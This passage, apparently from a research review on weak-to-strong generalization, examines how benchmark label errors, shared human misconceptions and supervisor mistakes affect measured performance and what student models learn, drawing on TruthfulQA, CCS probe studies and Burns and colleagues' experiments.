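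The Social IQa figure mixes errors with legitimate disagreement. When people rated each answer separately for plausibility, the top-rated answer differed from the gold label on 22.4% of the questions. In one of them, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud", "relieved" and "accomplished" all seem reasonable, but raters found "proud" the most plausible of the three, and it isn't the gold label.

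Converting a multiple-choice question to yes-or-no items can turn one labeling error into two. If the answer key has the wrong option, the item with that option is mislabeled as right, and the item with the correct option is mislabeled as wrong.

HellaSwag also has a flaw that correcting the labels wouldn't remove. Qwen 2.5 32B picks the gold ending about 70% of the time without seeing the start of the passage, while guessing would give 25%. Many of the machine-written endings are nonsense, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. A student could therefore get a high PGR largely by recognizing which ending a person wrote.

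### Harder benchmarks

Wrong labels are a bigger problem on difficult tests, partly because fewer people can check the answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Of the virology questions checked, 57% contained errors, and a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues used MMLU's answers in place of expert judgment. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items checked in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. Models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher on the corrected versions.

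Label errors also matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, the wrong labels cause few of the apparent mistakes of a model whose true error rate is 40%, but most of the apparent mistakes of a model whose true error rate is 1%.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists to examine 308 answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or answer key and 95 to automatic graders that rejected correct answers, for instance because the model had written *P*/(3√6) instead of the equivalent √6*P*/18. Only 19 were the model's own mistakes.

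On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. This rise overstates the effect of the corrections because the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed in an earlier run, then discarded 86 faulty ones out of 202. Discarding questions that a model tends to fail raises its score even if the questions are sound. The results for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing because the physicists checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that test rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Many of the faults were missing assumptions rather than wrong answers.

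Even specialists who have worked out a problem themselves can get the answer wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists who already had solutions. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that the original solutions to these problems had subtle errors and that Astra was right each time.

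People could recognize Astra's answers as correct because anyone with the skill can redo a physics calculation. The specialists' labels were human judgments about questions whose answers don't depend on those judgments, and the specialists checked again when the model's answers differed from their labels.

Agreement among models can also help locate wrong labels. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 94 medical exam questions on which none of twelve models matched the key and at least eight chose the same alternative. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend them, checked its objections. Both found fault with the key in 59 cases. The key survived review in the other 35, so most of the models had apparently chosen the same wrong answer. The reviewers were also models, so they may share some of the mistakes of those that took the exam.

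*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses statistical checks, such as flagging a question as possibly faulty when models that do worse on the other questions are more likely to pass it. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. These included math problems whose answer keys treated depreciation and percentage growth as linear, though both are exponential. A model could learn this mistake because it follows a rule, unlike a copying error.

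### When a majority vote helps

Some datasets collect several labels for each item in the hope that the majority will correct individual mistakes. Suppose that five annotators err independently and that each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If five annotators vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator. With 25 annotators, the gap widens to 98% versus 15%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century.

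Real datasets contain both straightforward and misleading questions. If a dataset has 750 straightforward questions that 80% of people get right and 250 misleading ones that only 40% get right, an average annotator is still right 70% of the time.

| Labels per item | Errors on straightforward questions | Errors on misleading questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Majority of five | 43 | 171 | 214 |
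| Majority of a very large crowd | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Five votes reduce the total number of errors, but the share on misleading questions rises from half to four fifths. With a very large crowd, every remaining error is a popular misconception. So voting makes the labels more accurate overall but their errors more systematic.

Crowd labels can differ a good deal from expert labels when a task requires training. Chong and colleagues used a dataset of tweets in which 17 experts had labeled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers later labeled the same words, and their majority label matched the experts' label only 79.5% of the time. Parts of speech follow conventions that linguists learn and most people don't, so a larger crowd wouldn't necessarily have come closer.

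### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking people a second question can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong, which a vote alone can't do. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it comes second in the vote.

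One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect others to say the same. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a high share of yes votes, and "no" gets a larger share than predicted.

To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes given that it isn't. People who are unsure which is true will predict a figure in between, perhaps 75%. The real vote is 60%, which is below the prediction, so the method picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the vote would be 90%, which is above the prediction, so the method would pick "yes". In both cases the correct answer gets more votes than predicted, provided that people have a reasonable idea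 of how the vote would go in each case.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

The method works only if some people know the right answer and realize that others don't. It could therefore correct many popular misconceptions, but not a mistake that everyone in the group makes. Dataset makers seldom ask annotators to predict one another's answers, so researchers usually can't apply the method to existing labels.

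### What wrong labels do to PGR

We can easily calculate how wrong labels change a model's accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Let *a* be the share of items on which the model matches the consensus label, *e* the share on which that label is wrong, and *s* the share on which the model matches a wrong label.

Where the label is right, the model is right whenever it matches, which happens on a share *a* − *s* of all items. Where the label is wrong, the model is right whenever it doesn't match, because there are only two possible answers. That adds *e* − *s*. So

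accuracy against truth = *a* + *e* − 2*s*.

A model's score against the gold labels is higher than its true accuracy if it repeats more than half of the wrong labels. The score is too low if it repeats fewer than half, and correct if it repeats exactly half.

For example, suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong labels. The supervisor matches 700 labels, the student 800 and the ceiling model 900, so PGR against the labels is 0.5. The supervisor repeats 70 of the wrong labels and the ceiling model 90. The table shows three possible students.

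| Model | Labels matched | Wrong labels repeated | Correct answers | PGR against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 700 | 70 | 660 | |
| Ceiling | 900 | 90 | 820 | |
| Student, first case | 800 | 80 | 740 | 0.5 |
| Student, second case | 800 | 100 | 700 | 0.25 |
| Student, third case | 800 | 10 | 880 | 1.38 |

All three students have the same published score, but the one that repeats every wrong label has closed only a quarter of the real gap, while the one that repeats just ten is more accurate than the ceiling model.

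The error rate *e* is the same for all three models, so it cancels when we subtract one accuracy from another. If we write *W*, *S* and *C* for the shares of labels that the supervisor, student and ceiling match, and mark each model's *s* with the same letter, then

PGR against truth = [(*S* − *W*) − 2(*s*_S − *s*_W)] / [(*C* − *W*) − 2(*s*_C − *s*_W)].

Only differences in how often the models repeat wrong labels affect the result. For example, suppose the three models' true accuracies are 60%, 75% and 85%, so the true PGR is 0.6, and 20% of the test labels are flipped at random. A model then repeats a wrong label only when it makes a mistake on that item. The measured accuracies fall to 56%, 65% and 71%, but PGR is 9/15, which is still 0.6.

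The pattern of the errors matters more than their rate. One label in five can be wrong without changing PGR, apart from chance variation. With a different pattern, one wrong label in ten can be enough to keep PGR from showing whether the student is poor, better than the ceiling, or anywhere in between. The rate still limits how much the errors can change PGR, because a model can't repeat more wrong labels than there are. If 1% of labels are wrong and the true gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, PGR differs by at most 0.1 between a student that repeats all the wrong labels and one that repeats none. In a dataset like HellaSwag, labels that mark the wrong answer as best can't change PGR much on their own unless the gap is narrow.

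Burns and colleagues found that sets of training labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors also led to very different PGRs.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often real models repeat annotators' mistakes. Nahum and colleagues audited four datasets and found that about 13% of the labels were wrong. Correcting these labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, so it had repeated only about an eighth of the errors. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from 76% to 73%, so it had repeated about three fifths. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on other labels from the same datasets and could have learned the annotators' habits, while GPT-4 had only received instructions. However, GPT-4 was one of the models used to flag items for rechecking, which exaggerates the contrast.

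Weak-to-strong experiments also train the supervisor and the ceiling model on gold labels. If those models learn the annotators' mistakes, as DeBERTa-v3 seems to have done, a student that repeats fewer of them could be better than its PGR suggests. A student with a strong human prior could instead repeat more of the mistakes than its supervisor does and be worse than its PGR suggests.

Image classifiers provide some evidence that more capable models can repeat more label errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. NASNet matched the wrong labels best but came 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last place to first. Some reversal is inevitable, because a model that gives the wrong label can't also give the right one. The selection also favored models like ResNet-18, because the similar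 ResNet-50 had flagged the images. On the full test set, the corrections left the models' ranking largely unchanged.

Chong and colleagues showed that a measured score can move in the opposite direction from the true one. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels in the tweet dataset with errors people had made, trained a model on the result, and tested it against both similarly flawed labels and the experts' labels. With the more realistic kinds of human error, adding errors raised the model's score on the flawed labels but lowered its accuracy on the experts' labels. Random errors did little harm to its accuracy.

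### When outcomes show what experts missed

Experts can also share a blind spot, and adding more experts with the same training wouldn't reveal it. A 2021 *Nature Medicine* study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues found one by using a different kind of label.

Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

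Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than the radiologist's grade. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out. Networks trained on less diverse groups of patients explained less of the difference.

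Reported pain is still a human judgment, but patients are judging the knee rather than the X-ray, so their reports could reveal what the radiologists' scale had missed. If the researchers had used the radiologists' grades as gold labels, a network that detected the additional signs of pain would have lost points whenever its output differed from the grade.

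## Whether language models absorb human misconceptions or see past them

Mistakes that many people share distort PGR only if models repeat them. Language models learn from text that contains many misconceptions, but also measurements, corrections and arguments. Early evidence suggested that models pick up the misconceptions, and that larger models pick up more. Newer models do much better on famous misconceptions, but this is weaker evidence of how they handle mistakes that nobody has corrected yet.

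### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. Two examples are whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

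The gold labels differ from popular belief by design. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, by standards similar to a scientific article's. Each question comes with a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. Claims that are true only within a tradition, such as that Libras are friendly, count as false. A model that perfectly simulated a typical person would therefore lose points here, but it would do very well on most of the datasets in the OpenAI experiments.

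On TruthfulQA, the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a single human participant who answered 250 of them with access to the web. The 94% therefore reflects what a careful person can look up rather than what the public believes. A model that simulated this participant would also score 94%, so TruthfulQA can measure whether a model avoids popular mistakes, but not whether it avoids mistakes that experts share.

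The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at predicting text, including the false things people write. They had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage, but the same trend appeared in models that weren't used to select the questions. Larger models did better on control questions with the same wording but no misconception, so the question format doesn't explain the trend.

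### Where newer models stand

The trend has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, came close to human performance on a two-option version of the test, so the test is probably too easy for the best models of 2026. Public leaderboards can't confirm this because they mostly list smaller or older models. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE leads llm-stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* with 77.5%, and in May 2026 Qwen3-235B led Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA* with about 82%.

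Some of the improvement comes from post-training, the RLHF and other training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Base models, which have had no post-training, now also seem to become more truthful as they grow, but they still score well below chatbots of similar general ability. Burns and colleagues used base models as the students in their weak-to-strong experiments, and these may have a stronger human prior than familiar chatbots do.

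Other tests of misconceptions give mixed results. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models about 50 claims, including that handwriting reveals personality. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, while people in an earlier study had accepted 51% to 63%. But all 50 claims count as false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The list also comes from a well-known book that debunks each claim, and the models' training data probably included discussions of it.

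The models had evidently learned both the myths and the refutations. Koopman and Zuccon had a model write a passage in support of each myth, then added the passages to the prompt and asked about the myths again. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% for GPT-4o, but fell from 8% to 4% for Llama 4. Passages against the myths reduced acceptance to zero for every model except GPT-4o, which still accepted 8%.

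In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), language models got 44.8% of 28 items about autism wrong, compared with 36.2% for the human participants. However, the best of these models was GPT-4, from 2023, and about a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person.

*MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions on misconceptions about MRI scanning. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got nine, and Llama 3.3 70B got eight. Ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison, but every model except Opus missed the same one. These models may have learned the same mistake from similar text, or the question may just be hard.

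### Passing the test without reading the question

A high score on TruthfulQA doesn't always require knowledge of the subject. The original multiple-choice version often listed several paraphrases of one false answer. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could score 79.6% without access to the questions.

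Evans and colleagues responded with the two-option version. They also argue that models hadn't relied much on such tricks, because nearly all the models scored higher with two options than with the full list. This is weak evidence, since guessing is also easier with two options.

The new version also contains surface clues to which answers are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including their length, how much they hedge and how many negations they contain. Without seeing the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, that is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on the llm-stats leaderboard. The most useful clue was negation, which opens 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones. This is natural in a test of misconceptions,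 where the right answer is often "No".

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs of answers that most reinforced these patterns. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, but 14 open models kept nearly the same ranking. The patterns therefore don't seem to explain why some models do better than others.

They also cite the research behind *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small language model trained on the answers alone scored 83%. This figure is harder to interpret because some answers contain the whole claim. A model that knows some medicine can judge "Coughing can't stop a heart attack" without seeing the question.

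Such clues are a particular problem in weak-to-strong experiments, because the student trains on labeled examples and could learn that answers containing "No" tend to be right. A method such as ICM, which looks for labels that follow a pattern, could pick up the same clue. TruthfulQA is therefore a better test for models that haven't trained on it than for models that have.

### Which human errors a model averages out

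A model that learns from many fallible people can make fewer mistakes than any of them. The chess models trained by Zhang and colleagues did this by playing their most probable move, which works like a majority vote. In practice, a setting called the temperature, *τ*, controls how strongly a language model favors its most probable outputs. If the model has learned probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it chooses option *i* with probability

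*p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*).

Suppose half of the players in some position find the best move, 30% choose a second move and 20% a third. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and finds the best move half the time. At 0.5 it finds it 66% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time. If the most popular move is a blunder, the model plays it at the same rates.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature lets a model outperform all its teachers in two idealized cases. In one, a single teacher makes random mistakes. In the other, each of several teachers is an expert in one area and guesses everywhere else. In both cases the wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer is still the most common.

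Lowering the temperature of the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 raised the share of its moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weaker players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. Presumably the 2000-rated player understands things that the 1500-rated player doesn't, and averaging can't supply it. However, the experiment didn't test shared mistakes directly.

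Text doesn't accurately reflect what people believe, because someone who knows that a belief is false has more reason to write about it than someone who takes it for granted. Corrections could therefore outnumber errors in a model's training text even if most people hold the false belief. Koopman and Zuccon suggest this as one possible reason why models accept so few psychology myths. This effect would help only with misconceptions that people have already debunked in writing.

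### True or merely consistent

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what models learn when correct and incorrect statements are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random for some models, while for others they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

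It would be misleading to compare the correct answer with just one wrong answer. If there are ten possible wrong answers, a model that merely matches the frequencies in its training data gives 50% to the correct answer and spreads the other 50% over the ten wrong ones. The correct answer then beats each of them, even though the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the errors could produce:

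share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(wrongᵢ)]

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%, where 50% means no preference. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%.

Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, and added another kind of error. These wrong answers were off by one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem, so a model could learn to predict the error.

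| Wrong answers in the training text | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied errors that the model can learn to predict | 43.1–44.7% |

The models thus modestly favored truth over random errors, but not over errors that followed a pattern they could learn. The lowest shares don't prove that the models favored the errors, since they may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. In one exception, the models favored the truth over a consistent false rule of a different design, with a share of 55.6% for the correct answer at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules are more complicated.

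When the errors were consistent, the model usually preferred the more common version. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The models also showed no preference for the original Wikipedia paragraphs when half of the set contained consistent errors, with every "France" changed to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on.

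These models were trained only on the two conflicting versions. In a real training set, a misconception can conflict with many other facts. If summer came when the Earth is closest to the Sun, Australia and Europe would have summer at the same time, and plenty of text shows that they don't. A large model could in principle use that text to reject the misconception. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training has no built-in preference for truth over consistent falsehood, so a model would need such evidence, or more correct statements than false ones, to favor the truth.

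### Finding an opinion instead of the truth

A model that has learned the truth may also represent what various people believe, and a method that searches for truth could find one of these beliefs instead. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for CCS, the method that looks for a signal with opposite values for a statement and its negation.

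Their proof that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS is short. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose that the probe gives the "yes" statement the probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "no" statement *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two terms of the loss are then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0 and min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

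This is a perfect score for a probe that has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Methods that had detected whether a review was positive now detected which word was there, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. CCS did this in many of its runs, and only the probe's random starting point determined which ones. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

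In another experiment, the task was to classify texts by topic. In the prompt's examples, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the answers Alice would give about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer.

Burns had hoped that a model would contain few enough truth-like features for researchers to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so requiring more kinds of consistency may not single out the truth.

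### Three challenges for unsupervised methods

Canavan and colleagues tested this problem and two others on more realistic data. They compared methods that use no labels, such as CCS, with easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a probe on an easy task with reliable labels and hope it carries over to a harder one. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, without post-training.

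Some features are more salient to language models than truth. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave labels closer to political leaning than to factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except certain ensembles still gave labels closer to political leaning.

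Similar failures occurred on other data. When Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could identify sexually explicit online comments, nearly every method tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. On math problems, they added a sentence saying that a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual verb tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it was more salient to the model.

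In practice, most of the available training examples might be of one kind, so Canavan and colleagues trained probes to detect malicious computer commands using data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model.

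**Questions without a definite answer.** The last dataset mixed math solutions with value judgments, such as the claim that people should have a right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the values. The researchers measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. This share is 50% if the method treats both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% if it is confident only about the math. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that were good at telling correct math solutions from incorrect ones.

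### How far the two remedies worked

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines the two approaches by training a probe on unlabeled examples of the hard task, which should reveal the concepts that matter there, and on labeled examples of the easy task, which should steer it toward truth. The second combines 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. The researchers weighted the probes either by whether they agreed with the rest of the ensemble or by how well they did on the easy task.

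Both remedies helped in some cases, but no method did well on all three challenges. On LIAR, the only methods whose labels were closer to factual correctness were ensembles of probes built with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most. But on the mixture of math and value judgments, one of these ensembles was relatively poor at telling correct math solutions from incorrect ones.

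Weighting probes by agreement can also fail, because several probes that track the same wrong feature can outweigh one that tracks the truth. Weighting them by performance on an easy task avoids this only if probes for the wrong feature do badly on that task. A probe for human belief would do well at judging which of two numbers is larger, because people can judge this correctly.

The LIAR result is limited evidence about misconceptions. An 8B model that answers without written reasoning may not know whether many of the statements are true, political leaning isn't itself a false belief, and the study didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. The failure was also easy to detect because leaning and correctness were uncorrelated. A method that tracked human belief would be harder to detect. What people believe is usually true, so the method would score well on most tests and fail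 only where people are wrong.

### Where the human prior is likely to win

The human prior is least worrying where people's mistakes are scattered, as in arithmetic slips, or where people have no firm belief, as with the gender of an unknown blogger. It is also manageable for famous misconceptions. Capable chatbots usually reject these because their training text contains the corrections, but a base model can still give the false answer, and so can a chatbot if the prompt presents the misconception as true.

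Political questions are riskier. A model may be better at predicting which side tends to make a claim than whether the claim is true, and searching for consistent answers does not favor the truth over political affiliation. The same problem could arise wherever a claim strongly signals group membership.

A model is most likely to absorb a human misconception when nearly everyone who writes about the subject shares it, it fits with the rest of what they write, and little of the text records outcomes that contradict it. One of Koopman and Zuccon's myths, that stress is the main cause of ulcers, once came close to meeting these conditions. Doctors widely blamed stress and stomach acid until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers. A model trained on today's text can learn the correction, but for a model trained only on text from before 1980, the magazines and medical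 textbooks in its training data would contain the same mistake. Researchers could train such a model and ask it about ulcers and other subjects on which experts have since changed their minds. Unlike TruthfulQA, this would test whether a model can see past a mistake before people have corrected it.

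## What students do when their training labels depart from the truth

Pretraining shapes a student's initial predictions, and fine-tuning then pushes them toward its supervisor's labels. Where those labels are wrong, the student may copy the mistake, answer correctly or make a different mistake. Burns and colleagues measured how often students copy their supervisors, and found that this depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

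### How many mistakes students copy

With unlimited data and training time, a student would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. The students in the OpenAI experiments had limited data and went through it only a few times, but they still copied some mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student gives the same answer on 80%, they can both be right on at most 70% of items. They must therefore share mistakes on at least 10% of items, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

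Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, right or wrong. Part of the trend is due simply to larger students being more accurate. If a student and its supervisor both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer, even if they made the mistake independently. Agreement also fell with size in chess, which is somewhat stronger evidence because two models seldom choose the same bad move by chance.

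Students copied the weak labels more as training went on. When a large student learned from a much weaker supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the gold labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked. On reward modeling, stopping at the gold-label peak added about 5 points.

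*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds in theory that, under some conditions, the student outperforms its teacher only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, so too many labels remove the advantage. Under other conditions, a student with a wide enough network benefits from more labels. Collecting more human labels to improve a model could therefore also give it more chances to learn the labelers' mistakes.

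A student that copies mistakes in its training labels may still represent the right answers. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train a linear probe on the largest model's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on gold labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the intended concept easier to read from the activations, despite the many mistakes in those labels. However, the probe needed gold labels to reach that accuracy, and the intended concept on these tasks was mostly human judgment.

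### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

To find out how much the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels. In one experiment, they recorded a model's activations on the SciQ science questions and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisor could use only some of the recorded numbers and the student could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. They compared three sets of labels:

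- **The supervisor's own labels.** The student improved very little on them, and agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Correct labels with random ones flipped**, to give the same accuracy as the supervisor's. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels, because it had no pattern of mistakes to learn.
- **The supervisor's labels with random flips added.** The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, but went no higher.

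The mixture is the most informative case for human supervision, because people make both careless slips and systematic mistakes. The student removed the slips but kept the systematic mistakes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar division for linear regression, where the student filters out much of the teacher's noise. But whatever the teacher can't represent at all limits the student's performance, even if the student could have learned it from better labels.

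Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models on several sets of labels, each with as many mistakes as a real supervisor's labels. For each set, they flipped the labels of random items, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the items on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied enormously across the sets. With random flips, students usually kept improving throughout training. With flips on the longest questions, which follow a rule that a model can easily learn, students began to copy the mistakes much sooner than with a real supervisor's labels.

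Accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai prove that when a student learns from several supervisors, the best weighting depends on which of their errors the student inherits. Weighting the supervisors by their own errors can do arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than the best weighting.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question saying whether the speaker thought the answer was correct, and took that opinion from the weak label. The student could then match its training labels perfectly just by repeating the opinion.

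| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average gain almost disappeared. The students presumably still had the relevant knowledge, since the same kinds of models and tasks had produced the encouraging results, but they could fit the labels more easily without using it.

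### Where human mistakes fall

Human mistakes are probably easier for a student to copy than random label flips, but harder than errors in labels written into the prompt. Shared misconceptions are probably easier to copy than a small model's mistakes, because they appear in the student's pretraining data and follow a consistent rule.

Some methods for spotting bad labels would miss such a rule. Guo and Yang ask the weak supervisor the same question several times and give less weight to labels that look unreliable. A person who firmly believes something false will give the same wrong answer each time, so the label will look reliable. Guo and Yang acknowledge that human labels could cause difficulties their method doesn't fully address, and mention annotator bias as one issue for future work.

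However, human labels also contain random mistakes, so a student can't copy them as completely as it can copy a label in its prompt.

Direct evidence is limited. In an experiment by Chong, Hong and Manning, training labels with realistic human errors did more harm than labels with random errors. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on mistaken human labels made language models less accurate than before. Neither result shows how a much more capable student would respond to a misconception that is common in its pretraining text.

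### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks was a training objective that makes the student rely more on its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy between the student's probability *p* and the target *t*,

CE(*p*, *t*) = −*t* log *p* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *t*. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the target is the weak label *w*. The confidence loss adds a second target, *ŝ*, which is the student's own current answer rounded to 0 or 1:

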